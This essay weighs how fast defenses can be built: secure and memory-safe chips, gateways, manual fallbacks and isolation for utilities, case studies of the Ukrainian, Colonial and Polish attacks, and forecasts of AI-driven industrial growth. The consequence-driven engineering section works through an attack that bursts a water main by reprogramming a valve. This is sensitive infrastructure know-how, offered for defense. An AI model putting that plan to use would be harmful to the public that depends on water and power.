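A new chip plant takes years to build. TSMC announced one in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. But security chips seldom need a new plant, because they are tiny and use older production methods. If a wafer holds 10,000 of them, replacing all one billion chips from the 2017 case would take 100,000 wafers. A plant that makes 40,000 wafers a month could supply those in two and a half months. It would take far longer to put the chips into new cards, passports and computers and get them to their owners.

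### Memory-safe hardware

Better chips could also prevent many software flaws from becoming break-ins. Programs in older languages such as C sometimes read or write outside the memory meant for them, which can let an attacker take control. Microsoft said in 2019 that such errors caused about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge and SRI International began work in 2010 on CHERI, a processor design that blocks such errors. On an ordinary processor, a program refers to memory by its address, which is just a number. With CHERI, each address also carries the limits of the area that the program may use and a hidden tag that software can't forge. If a program sets aside space for 100 characters and an attacker sends 500, the processor stops the program when it tries to write the 101st.

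Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, delivered prototype boards in January 2022, about twelve years after the research began. The company Codasip announced a commercial processor design in 2023. Memory tagging, a simpler protection, took less time. Arm announced it in 2018, and a phone with it went on sale in 2023. Memory tagging gives each area of memory one of 16 tags, so if the tags are random, an access to the wrong area still gets through about one time in 16.

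AI labor could speed up adapting software to CHERI. In 2021 one engineer adapted about six million lines of desktop software in three months by changing roughly 1,600 of them (about 0.026%). AI systems could do this for thousands of programs at once. But CHERI protects only devices that contain the new processor. If factories replace 5% of their controllers each year and every new one has CHERI, half will still lack it after ten years.

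AI systems might also rewrite old programs in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which needs no new hardware. That would be quicker than replacing chips in devices that accept updates and whose makers still have the source code. CHERI is more useful where rewriting is too risky or too expensive, since it can protect old C code with few changes. Companies that plan to buy equipment meant to last 20 years in the next few years have the most reason to ask for CHERI now.

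### Replacing old devices or shielding them

An owner who can't replace a controller yet can put a gateway in front of it, a newer device that checks who is sending each command before passing it on. A plant with 60 controllers in five areas might need only five gateways, which engineers could install within months. A gateway protects only the traffic that passes through it, as Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* points out. An attacker who infects a technician's laptop inside one area can still command every controller there.

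Suppose attackers have a 20% chance each year of breaking into an unprotected plant's controllers, and gateways would block four out of five break-ins, cutting the annual chance to 4%. Over the seven years the plant needs to replace its controllers, the chance of at least one break-in is 79% without gateways and 25% with them. If the owner relies on the gateways and never replaces the controllers, the chance reaches 56% over 20 years. Gateways are therefore useful while the plant waits for new controllers, but it still needs to replace the old ones.

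Gateways also go out of support, like other edge devices. If a gateway is supported for five years, a plant will need four sets of them during a controller's 20-year life. If the owner forgets to replace them, the insecure controller is left behind an unsupported gateway.

Another approach adds authentication to the old equipment's own messages. *Quantifying Control Performance Loss for a Least Significant Bits Authentication Scheme* (Wolleswinkel and Ferrari, 2026) describes a way to put a code in the last digits of each measurement or command, where a small error matters least. If the code takes up four bits of a 16-bit pressure reading, a gauge that covers 0 to 100 bar can distinguish steps of about 0.024 bar instead of 0.0015. A forged message has a one in 16 chance of carrying the right four-bit code, so an attacker who sends several forgeries will almost certainly set off an alarm.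 In a test on a control system for a hydroelectric turbine, the scheme detected attacks with some loss of control performance. It may suit slow processes such as filling a reservoir better than machines that need very fine control.

Shielding works best where a few gateways can cover many devices in one place. It does nothing for identity cards that people carry, and little for a pump station that has one controller and is miles from the nearest engineer. The operator of such a station may have to either replace the controller or, if staff can still run the pump by hand, disconnect the station from the network.

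## Manual fallbacks and physical isolation for infrastructure

A water company can safely disconnect a pump station from its network only if the pumps keep running afterward, or if somebody can go there and run them by hand. Utilities control most of their pumps, breakers and turbines through computer systems called operational technology. In manual operation, workers at the site turn the valves, close the breakers and read the gauges themselves.

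An air-gapped control system has no cable or radio link to any other network. A one-way data link, or data diode, lets information out of the plant but not in, so head office can watch the pressure readings but cannot send commands. It usually consists of an optical fiber with a light source at the plant's end and only a light sensor at the other.

The simplest fallback is a switch on the pump's panel with settings for hand, off and automatic. In the hand position, power reaches the motor whatever the controller does. On some newer panels the switch only sends a signal to the controller, so an attacker who disables the controller also disables the switch. Owners have to check the wiring at each site to find out which kind of switch it has.

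### Limits that software can't change

A relief valve is a plug that a spring holds against an opening in a tank or pipe. If the opening measures 20 square centimeters and the valve should open at 10 bar, engineers fit a spring that pushes with 2,000 newtons. Above 10 bar the fluid pushes harder than the spring and escapes. An attacker who controlled every computer in the plant could falsify every reading and run the pumps at full speed, but the valve would still open at 10 bar. The spring can't receive commands, so even a skilled attacker would need someone at the valve with a wrench to change its setting.

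Attackers can tamper with safety systems that run on software. In 2017 attackers broke into the computers that were supposed to shut down a Saudi petrochemical plant in an emergency. Protective relays, which open a breaker when the current gets too high, can have the same problem. In older relays, the current turns a metal disk against a spring until the disk closes a contact. Newer ones run software, and engineers can change their settings over a network. In a 2007 test, Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used a digital relay to repeatedly disconnect a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator from the grid and reconnect it out of step. This wrecked the generator in about three minutes.

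Mechanical limits can fail too. A relief valve may stick if nobody tests it. It also has to be large enough for the biggest flow an attacker could cause, which may exceed the flow in the worst accident its designers imagined. Each device guards against only one hazard, so engineers have to decide which hazards matter most.

### Planning from the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory developed a four-phase method for this decision, called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. Engineers who use it assume that a determined attacker will get in, so they don't score how likely an attack is. The following example applies the method to an imaginary waterworks that serves 100,000 people.

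In the first phase, consequence prioritization, managers and engineers list the worst things an attacker could do with the equipment and score the damage from 0 to 5. The laboratory's own criteria also include the cost of recovery and whether operators could still trust their systems afterward.

| Event | People affected | Duration | Danger to health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing system locked | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
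| Pumps off for six hours | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Ten times the usual dose of caustic soda in the water | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Main pipe to the town bursts | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The second phase, system-of-systems analysis, traces everything the two worst events depend on. Closing the valve at the plant's outlet too fast could cause a burst, so the team records the valve's motor, its controller, the contractor who maintains it and every place that stores its drawings.

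In the third phase, consequence-based targeting, the team plans the attack as an attacker would. In its plan, the attacker steals the contractor's password, learns the valve's speed from the drawings and reprograms it to shut in two seconds. The water in the 3-kilometer pipe is moving at 1.5 meters per second. Stopping it suddenly raises the pressure by the water's density times the speed of the pressure wave times the speed of the water, or 1,000 × 1,200 × 1.5, which is 1.8 million pascals (18 bar). Added to the normal 6 bar, that makes 24 bar in a pipe that can safely hold 16.

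The fourth phase is mitigation and protection. Better passwords would make the attack less likely, but a gearbox that slows the valve can make it impossible. The pressure wave takes 5 seconds to travel along the pipe and back. If the gears make the valve take 60 seconds to close, the surge falls to about 5/60 of 18 bar, or 1.5 bar, and the pressure in the pipe never exceeds 7.5 bar. This works only if the motor turns at a fixed speed that software can't raise. For the caustic soda, the plant could install a smaller dosing pump that delivers at most one and a half times the usual dose, even at full speed.

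AI labor suits the middle phases because they consist mostly of reading thousands of drawings and contracts and thinking like an attacker. But a crew still has to order the gearbox and fit it while the valve is out of service. The finished plan would also be very useful to a real attacker, so the company would have to guard it closely.

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

At about 3:35 p.m. on December 23, 2015, attackers who had spent more than six months inside the networks of Ukrainian electricity distributors began remotely opening the companies' circuit breakers. They disconnected 30 substations at one company, and about 225,000 customers across three companies lost power. The attackers also locked operators out, wiped computers and flooded a call center so that customers couldn't report the outage.

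The breakers still worked. Crews drove to the substations and closed them by hand, and everyone had power again within six hours. Customers went without about 73 megawatt-hours of electricity, roughly 0.015% of what the country used in a day. But the crews couldn't restore remote control, because the attackers had overwritten the software in communication devices at 16 substations. More than two months later, workers still had to operate those breakers on site.

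Attackers can target manual recovery itself. In December 2016 attackers cut power to part of Kyiv, and crews restored it by hand in just over an hour. The attackers had also tried and failed to disable protective relays with their software. Analysts at the security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers may have wanted crews to damage the equipment by reconnecting the lines without protection. A relay with no network connection would have protected the lines even if the software had worked.

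### Norsk Hydro and Colonial Pipeline

Around midnight on March 18, 2019, ransomware, which encrypts files until the victim pays, began spreading through the Norwegian aluminum company Norsk Hydro. It hit 22,000 computers at 170 sites. The company refused to pay. Its workers used pen and paper and ran production lines by hand, and some long-retired employees came back to help.

Manual work kept the smelters close to normal output, which mattered because molten aluminum can freeze in its pots if the power stops for more than a few hours. It helped much less with products that depended on detailed digital orders. A week after the attack, most of the division that presses aluminum into shapes was running at 70% to 80% of capacity, but its unit that makes parts for buildings had almost stopped. The attack cost the company about $65 million to $75 million in the first half of the year.

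Colonial Pipeline carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on May 7, 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a company computer. By 6:10 a.m. the company had shut down the whole pipeline, although the ransomware had hit only its office systems. The shutdown covered 8,850 kilometers and caused a week of fuel shortages, according to *CI Fortify* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate.

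Colonial ran some sections by hand and delivered about 967,000 barrels by May 11, less than a tenth of the roughly ten million it would have moved in those four days at its usual 2.5 million a day. The company paid a $4.4 million ransom and restarted the pipeline at about 5 p.m. on May 12. Hand-turned valves couldn't have replaced normal operation, but an air gap might have let Colonial keep pumping if its managers had been sure the attackers couldn't reach the controls and had a way to record who owed what for the fuel.

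### The attacks on Polish energy sites

On December 29, 2025, in cold and snowy weather, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. They loaded corrupted software onto some controllers and deleted the files on others. The grid companies could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the farms kept generating, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber response team. The damaged controllers relayed information and commands, and the turbines could run without them. At a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, security software blocked a program meant to destroy data.

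A smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 people, came closer to shutting down. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs what happened.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| December 18–25 | The attacker explores the plant's network |
| December 29, about 5:30 a.m. | The attacker returns |
| About 7:00 | A steam turbine and the system that treats its water stop |
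| About 7:30 | Operators begin restoring the controllers |
| About 10:10 | The attacker's last activity in the plant |

The attacker had stopped the controllers and set passwords on them. Operators reset them to factory settings and reloaded saved copies of their programs. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The recovery depended on people at the plant who had good backups. They started while the attacker was still in the network. The recovery also erased the controllers' logs. Because contractors were doing maintenance that day, the plant at first blamed them for the shutdown, and CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

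The attacker reached the heating plant through a private cellular network that a grid company used to communicate with its sites. Owners considered this network separate from the internet, but any device on it could contact any other. The attacker broke into a wind farm over the internet, used its cellular router to enter the private network and found a controller at the plant that still had its default password. Such settings were common in Poland, and CERT Polska believes they are widespread elsewhere.

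In July 2026, hackers also attacked hundreds of American water systems in at least 12 states, mostly through devices that should never have been on the internet, according to *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026). *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported that some utilities disconnected their systems and switched to manual operation, and some told customers to boil their water. In Alpena Township, Michigan, only remote monitoring failed and water kept flowing (DysruptionHub, 2026, *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack*).

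### Why fallbacks take years to build

Suppose a water company has 120 unstaffed pump stations and 40 field workers. Keeping one person at a station around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for weekends, holidays and illness, so staffing every station would take 600. The company could instead have each worker visit eight stations per eight-hour shift. That takes 15 people on duty at a time, or 75 employees.

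Visiting a station once a shift works only if its tanks hold enough water. A town that uses 100 cubic meters an hour needs 800 cubic meters of storage to last an eight-hour shift. If the tanks hold only 200, somebody has to return every two hours, and the company needs 300 employees instead of 75. Building bigger tanks takes land, permits and concrete, and probably a year or more. Stations without a working hand switch also need new panels, and substations may need breakers that crews can operate on site.

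AI labor could write instructions for all 120 stations in a day, find the best routes for visiting them, and run simulated emergencies for trainees. But each worker still has to start real pumps, and the company has to test the whole fallback. If it can safely disconnect the network only during the low-demand season, it gets one full test a year. If that test reveals a missing part, the company has to wait another year to confirm that the fallback works.

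The extra staff need not cost much. Employing 35 more full-time field workers at $90,000 each would cost about $3.2 million a year. Training 35 office workers or recent retirees as reservists for four days a year, at $360 a day each, would cost about $50,000. The reservists would be slower and make more mistakes, but they could open valves and read gauges under an experienced worker's direction.

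### How skills fade

Operators learn to run a plant by running it, and automation takes away that practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed this out in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the easy work and leave operators to handle emergencies, which are the hardest part of the job and the part they practice least.

Pilots offer some of the best evidence. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their skill at handling the controls and scanning the instruments had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognizing an instrument failure. If utility workers are similar, they will remember how to close a breaker but may struggle to decide which one to close first. Drills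 should therefore include making decisions as well as operating switches, and AI-run simulations could help a lot with the decisions.

Companies also lose experience with manual operation when workers leave. If a utility last ran its system by hand in 2010 and 6% of its operators have left each year since, only about 37% of today's operators have ever done it. Colonial's chief executive told Congress that many of the workers who used to run the pipeline manually had retired or were about to. Norsk Hydro could still call on its retirees, but a company that automated its plants 30 years ago may no longer be able to reach anyone who ran them by hand.

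### Guidance on running while isolated

In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate's CI Fortify program asked operators of critical infrastructure to be able to cut their vital systems off from all other networks for three months while maintaining essential services, and to be able to rebuild those systems completely from tested offline backups. The American agency CISA began its own CI Fortify program on May 5, 2026. It wants operators to be ready to run in isolation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive, and to practice switching to manual operation in case isolation fails. It also wants them to assume that phones, the internet and suppliers are unreliable and that attackers may already be inside their control networks.

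CISA's CI Fortify program isn't binding, so a small water company with no spare money may do little until somebody pays for the work. The law firm Crowell & Moring does expect insurers and courts to refer to the program after an attack (*CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026)).

In July the two agencies and their partners published more detailed advice in the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026). *CI Fortify* advises operators to first identify the customers who depend most on their service, such as hospitals and military bases, and the smallest set of systems that can keep the service going. Operators then set a target for those customers, such as a number of gallons a day or megawatts. After that they group their systems by importance, map every connection, build points where they can disconnect, and write and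 test a plan.

The advice distinguishes separation, in which control systems share no switches, routers or computers with other networks, from isolation, the ability to disconnect and keep operating. Separation takes longer. A plant may depend on the office network without anyone realizing it, perhaps to set its clocks, check passwords or store backups. The agencies recommend testing all vital systems together, because testing one alone may not reveal what it needs from another. They also recommend keeping a paper copy of the plan.

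Operators can disconnect in stages. In the agencies' example, an electricity company first blocks remote workers, then remote access from its own offices, then every link to office systems. It then drops its less important links to neighboring grid companies, and finally isolates its vital systems completely. Managers decide in advance what would trigger each stage, so staff don't have to debate it during an attack.

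### The FBI's warning on AI-enabled campaigns

On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organizations worldwide, in several critical infrastructure sectors. The bureau didn't name any victims or attackers (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). One of the tools, ARTEX, has been in use since at least August. The FBI lists 102 internet addresses linked to the attacks and describes agents that quickly change failed requests and move straight on to new passwords (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

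That persistence would have mattered in Poland. At the wind and solar farms, the attack seems to have relied partly on scripts that abandoned a section of the network after one failure. At the heating plant, the attacker failed to reach some motor controls because they used a different port, or numbered channel, from the one tried. An AI agent would probably have tried other ports. It could also shorten the weeks or months that human attackers spend learning how a plant works, leaving defenders less time to notice the intrusion.

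The FBI wants organizations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, with staff reviewing the action afterward. This is sensible for an office computer, but automatically cutting off a pump station could stop the water supply unless the station can run on its own. A working fallback therefore lets a utility respond as fast as the attack moves, instead of waiting for a person to decide.

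Operators can isolate some equipment quickly. Consultant Patrick Miller argues in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) that plants that can't patch within three days can still take their equipment off the internet. AI labor can find exposed devices and identify their owners, and an engineer can disconnect many of them in an afternoon. Disconnecting devices from the internet wouldn't have stopped the attack on the Polish heating plant, because its controller wasn't online.

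### What isolation costs

Remote control saves utilities money because one operator can watch dozens of sites. An isolated water company would have to pay people to drive between sites and would notice leaks later. A grid company without remote data would keep more spare generation running and restore power more slowly after storms. Storms are much more common than cyberattacks, so permanent isolation could cause more hours of blackout than it prevents. A one-way link out of the plant avoids part of this loss, since operators could still see a fault and send a crew. But many programs wait for a reply to each message they send, and a badly installed link can disrupt the plant by blocking those replies.

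Malware can also cross an air gap. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site and was discovered in 2010, probably got in on a USB drive. The agencies warn that isolated systems miss security updates, that staff rely more on such drives, and that the machines used to scan the drives for malware may be out of date. An air gap that lasts three months therefore requires a safe procedure for bringing in files and staff who follow it even when tired and rushed.

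Some services can't run in isolation. A large grid has to match supply to demand every second, and a company with hundreds of remote sites often has to use a phone company's network. The Australian Signals Directorate advises such operators to encrypt those links with separate devices, strengthen the boundaries around their control systems and prepare to rebuild them quickly. If the telephones still worked, grid controllers could direct power stations by phone, but they would need larger reserves and there would be more blackouts.

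Manual operation also can't replace broken equipment, such as a destroyed transformer. A plant that loses its controllers may have to run at reduced output until new ones arrive. Even so, 75 people who can supply half the usual water would keep a town's hospital open and toilets working. A company can start training them long before its new controllers are ready.

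## Whether AI-run factories and construction will shorten the lead times

The lead times in the eight cases are based on people continuing to make machines and put up buildings at roughly today's pace. If AI systems also ran the toolmakers' workshops and the building crews, a defender could start later and build faster, and would have much less reason to start the slow defenses first.

### The case for an industrial explosion

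Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for Forethought, that physical production could speed up enormously once AI can do human work. The supply of workers limits production because companies can't build workers the way they build machines. Robots that could do any physical job would remove that limit, because robot factories could then build more robot factories.

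Davidson and Hadshar expect the process to begin with AI systems directing human workers. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch and advise each of them and reorganize the whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double each worker's output, and that running every firm as well as the best ones could triple output again. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round to about ten.

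Defenses could benefit from this stage soonest because nobody would have to build a robot first. For instance, an AI could guide a newly trained electrician through wiring a pump station over an earpiece. But a factor of ten looks optimistic, because the best firms often have better equipment too, and advice alone won't supply it. Davidson and Hadshar make some allowance for that.

Next, robots would replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how fast the robots could multiply. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. If they made only more buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that to one. The other estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people who earn $40,000 each. It would pay for itself in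 five months, but the expense of building new factories that fast raises the estimated doubling time to about a year. The number of robots in the world last doubled over six years.

Robots would also become cheaper to make with experience. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in number, and each of the first three took a year, the next three would take 18 months in total and the three after that nine months. After five and a quarter years there would be 512 times as many robots. In a final stage, tiny machines might copy themselves within days or weeks, as fruit flies and rats do. Davidson and Hadshar call their note rough and say they aren't very confident in its methods.

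*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar doubling time from more detailed data, American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder assumes that robots and AI do all the work but that production methods stay as they were in 2017. Physical output could then double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if factories also change their methods to suit robots.

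Cotra describes the same order of events in the 80,000 Hours interview. Cotra expects that in the early 2030s AI systems will outdo the best human experts at any job done on a computer. They could then control enough machinery to run chip factories, repair the equipment and gather the raw materials "maybe within a year, maybe within a couple years", though Cotra is very uncertain how hard this would be. The interview took place before Cotra decided that the software forecasts had been too conservative, so the dates might be earlier now.

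### What would slow it down

Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy that already consists mostly of machinery, metals and construction. Today's economy makes many consumer goods and services but few machine tools, so Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

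Materials seem to matter less than electricity. Binder estimates in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* that mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc might need two or three times as much equipment per ton as the best deposits run out, but that this would add only about eight days to a doubling time of 10 or 11 months. Oil is a bigger problem, since building an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Switching to solar or nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

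Some readers of that article thought advanced chips, which have a long and complicated supply chain, would be the hardest industry to double every year. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that companies could make up for long construction times by starting more plants. But he said he hadn't investigated the question in detail. A plant that takes four years to build can't be ready in two, however many others start at the same time, so the objection is strongest in the first few years.

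Permits could also delay construction. CURT (2025), an association of companies that commission large construction projects, reports that substations, transformers and power lines need lengthy approvals and take several years to build. Binder thinks competition would overcome most regulation, because if one American state banned the robots, factories would move to a neighboring state. That might work for a mask factory, but a hospital's ventilation and a town's pump stations have to stay where they are.

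A boom could make the wait for a defense longer for a time. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheaper. Suppose a toolmaker makes ten machines a month and has orders for 180, so a new customer waits 18 months. AI management doubles its output to 20 a month, which cuts the wait to nine months. But the boom also raises new orders from ten a month to 30. After a year the toolmaker has 300 orders and a 15-month wait. After two years it has 420 orders and a 21-month wait, longer than before the boom. A government would avoid this if it had already placed its order or could legally move to the front of the line.

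All of these growth rates also depend on robots being able to do nearly every job. Binder accepts that full automation may not happen, as economists who expect slow growth believe. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone could move to that task. But retraining 19 out of 20 workers would take years, even with AI teachers.

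The blog Bayesian Investor takes a position between Binder's and that of Jones and Tonetti, in whose model slow human tasks hold back growth. Its author expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios. Output would double every 2.6 years at 30% and every 5.7 years at 13%. The author thinks robots now learn well enough that the remaining obstacles are ordinary hardware engineering and the cost of training, rather than missing ideas. Jones's examples of tasks that could resist automation for decades include rewiring a renovated building, which is similar to fitting ultraviolet lamps or hand switches for pumps. The blog's author expects that by about 2030 AI will outdo people at any such task that growth depends on. This forecast extends METR's trend, which comes largely from software tasks, to work with hands and tools, and that is the weakest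 step in the argument.

### Robots at work in 2026

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At 9% a year the number doubles every eight years, which is slower than the last doubling. China installed 354,000 of the year's new robots, or 59%, and the federation expects the Chinese market to grow by only 5% to 10% a year through 2029 (Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026)). Most industrial robots repeat motions that an engineer has programmed for one job, so setting up a new line with them still takes a lot of skilled work.

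Humanoid robots, which companies hope will do many different jobs, are growing in number much faster, from a small base. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm IDC that makers shipped close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 70% went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centers that collect training data, and the remaining 7,500 or so went to real work.

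The table combines results from Sellers, Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) and Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026).

| Robot | Task | Result | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agility's Digit | Moving storage bins in a Georgia warehouse | More than 100,000 bins since 2024 | Paid work |
| Figure 02 | Loading sheet metal at a BMW plant | More than 90,000 parts in 11 months | Factory deployment, now over |
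| PIABOT's G2 | Assembling seat-belt parts | 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error | One-shift trial |
| Figure's newer robots | Tidying, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% of attempts succeeded | Company's own test |

Humanoid robots are doing paid work, but not much of it. Agility earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026, and its slides show three robots at the Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Neither company has said how many bins a robot moves per hour. Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours across all its sites and about 125,000 bins moved at its two best-documented customers. That works out to about two bins an hour, but the true rate is probably higher because some of those hours went to other sites and tests. GXO's chief executive said the company hasn't yet made a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years.

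Reliability matters even more on a building site, where a job has many steps and no two rooms are alike. Digit is about 98% accurate at its one task in the Georgia warehouse. At 98% per step, a robot would finish a ten-step job 82% of the time. At 56%, the rate in unfamiliar homes, it would finish about 0.3% of the time. But the robots tested in those homes succeeded only 9% of the time without training on a large set of human behavior, so the rate can rise quickly.

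Orders for humanoid robots are growing. GXO plans to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026)). Tesla has started a production line for its Optimus robot in California. It expects to take at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week, and to start selling them to other companies around the end of 2027. But the research firm Gartner predicts that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in regular production or supply-chain work through 2028.

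IDC expects makers to ship more than 750,000 humanoid robots a year by 2030. If each worked around the clock and replaced three people, one year's output would do the work of about 2.3 million workers, spread across every industry in the world. The American construction industry alone employs about eight million people.

Construction has less of a record of automation than manufacturing. Companies already sell machines that print a floor plan onto bare concrete, drill rows of holes in ceilings or tie reinforcing bars, but each does one step and people do the rest. Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, cites some estimates that American construction workers produced only about 10% more per hour in 2010 than in 1947. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* gives productivity growth of 0.4% a year for construction and 3% for manufacturing between 2000 and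 2022.

### What made earlier projects fast

People have sometimes built very quickly without any help from advanced AI.

| Project | What the builders delivered | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty cargo ships, 1941–1945 | 2,710 ships | About 230 days per ship at first, later about 42 |
| Huoshenshan hospital, Wuhan, 2020 | 1,000 beds | 10 days |
| Leishenshan hospital, Wuhan, 2020 | 1,600 beds | About two weeks |
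| Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, 2019 | A working factory | 168 days |
| xAI's first Colossus data center, Memphis, 2024 | 100,000 AI chips | 122 days |

Design choices saved much of this time. American shipyards built the same simple freighter over and over, and welded large sections together on the ground before lifting them into place. They used an old-fashioned steam engine because the navy needed the factories that made modern turbines. The engineers in Wuhan adapted the plans of a hospital that Beijing had built for SARS patients in 2003. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, moved into an empty appliance factory, so it didn't have to put up a building.

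Several of these build times also leave out much of the work, which was done beforehand. The ten days for Wuhan's hospital exclude the time that factories spent making the prefabricated rooms, and the 122 days for Colossus exclude the months it takes to make the chips. As a publicity stunt in November 1942, a California yard launched a Liberty ship less than five days after laying its keel, but its workers had already assembled many of the sections.

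Labor explains much of the speed in Wuhan. About 7,000 people worked day and night on the first hospital. If each worked 12 hours a day for ten days, they put in 840,000 hours, about two years of work for a crew of 200 on a 40-hour week. Robots could supply that kind of speed almost anywhere, provided that the work can be divided among many workers. Fitting out 1,000 hospital rooms can be divided this way, but winding a single transformer coil cannot. The shipyards also hired hundreds of thousands of people, but the economist Peter Thompson later found that new equipment explained much of the productivity gain that others had attributed to practice.

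Spending mostly got buyers served sooner. xAI could pay for 100,000 scarce chips, and other buyers then waited longer for theirs. The American government's spending on shipyards increased total supply more because it paid for new yards.

Waivers saved time but put burdens on other people. Wuhan's officials were also the hospitals' customer, so nobody could hold up the plans. xAI brought in mobile gas turbines because the local grid couldn't yet supply enough power, and ran some of them for about a year before the county granted a permit for 15 in July 2025. Residents complained about the pollution. Building quickly also reduced quality. Many Liberty ships developed cracks in their welded hulls, and three broke in two. The Wuhan hospitals were temporary and closed within about three months.

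These projects suggest that governments could already shorten construction dramatically if they wanted a defense badly enough. They are much weaker evidence about custom machines, because the shipyards avoided the turbine shortage by choosing another engine, and xAI and the Wuhan builders bought things that suppliers already knew how to make in bulk. Putting a mask factory in an empty warehouse would save a year of construction, but its machines would still take 18 months to arrive. A defender who wants Wuhan's speed should therefore choose equipment that is already in production, even if it is worse.

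### A stockpile of instructions

Eighteen companies made engines for the Liberty ships from the same drawings, and their parts were interchangeable. ASPR, which runs the federal medical reserve, wants to do something similar for medical supplies. In June 2026 it announced a prize of up to $2.04 million for designs of a "digital stockpile", which would be a secure store of manufacturing specifications linked to a network of American manufacturers that officials had vetted in advance. In a shortage, those firms could begin production without first having to find the specifications and prove they could follow them.

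Up to eight teams will win $5,000 each for their concepts, and up to three will win $150,000 each after pitching in Washington. Those teams can earn up to $150,000 more as they develop the idea. The finalists will share up to $1.1 million for testing their systems in simulated emergencies. The whole prize costs only as much as 50,000 to 100,000 reusable masks, so it is a cheap way to find out whether the idea works.

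The network would save the most time on simple products that many workshops can make. In 2020, hospitals and 3D-printing companies designed, tested and began making nasal swabs within weeks. Respirators are harder because they need certified filters and a good seal. Design files can't replace the machines that make filter fabric, so the 2020 surge in mask demand would have overwhelmed a digital stockpile too. AI labor could adapt each specification to a particular firm's machines, which is slow work for engineers.

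Storing tools along with the files would help more. At the rate in the respirator example, 120 molds could make 30 million face pieces in three months. If each mold cost $100,000, the set would cost $12 million, a small fraction of the price of 30 million finished masks. The owner would also have to store filters, or the machines to make them. Essential workers need masks within a day, so stored tools could only back up a stockpile of finished masks.

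### Whether faster factories would arrive in time

Even the people who expect the fastest factories expect several dangerous years before those factories arrive. Davidson and Hadshar expect thinking to speed up before building does, because a developer that has trained a capable AI system can run millions of copies of it, whereas manufacturers would need years to make millions of robots. Attacks that consist mostly of code would therefore speed up first, and even a biological attack takes far less physical work than protecting a whole country from one. In Binder's model, if AI able to do all human cognitive work arrived in 2028, electricity output would double only around 2032.

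The imaginary mask factory shows how early the robots would have to be available. It would take 28 months today, or 25 with instant design and permits. If the toolmaker also had no backlog and could deliver the machines in four months, construction would be the slowest step and the factory would take 19 months. If robots then worked around the clock and halved the construction time, it would take 13 months.

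A company that orders the factory now would open it in April 2029. Waiting for the 13-month version would be quicker only if it became available before March 2028, which is possible but unlikely. Tesla hopes to start selling its robots to other companies about three months before that date. Starting now also gives up very little, because robots that arrived in 2028 could help finish the factory.

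Waiting makes more sense for programs that would take decades. If plant owners start now and replace 5% of their insecure controllers each year, they will have replaced 30% after six years. If robots can do the wiring by then, they might finish the other 70% within a year or two. Owners would do better to replace the controllers at their most dangerous sites now than to pay for a rushed replacement everywhere.

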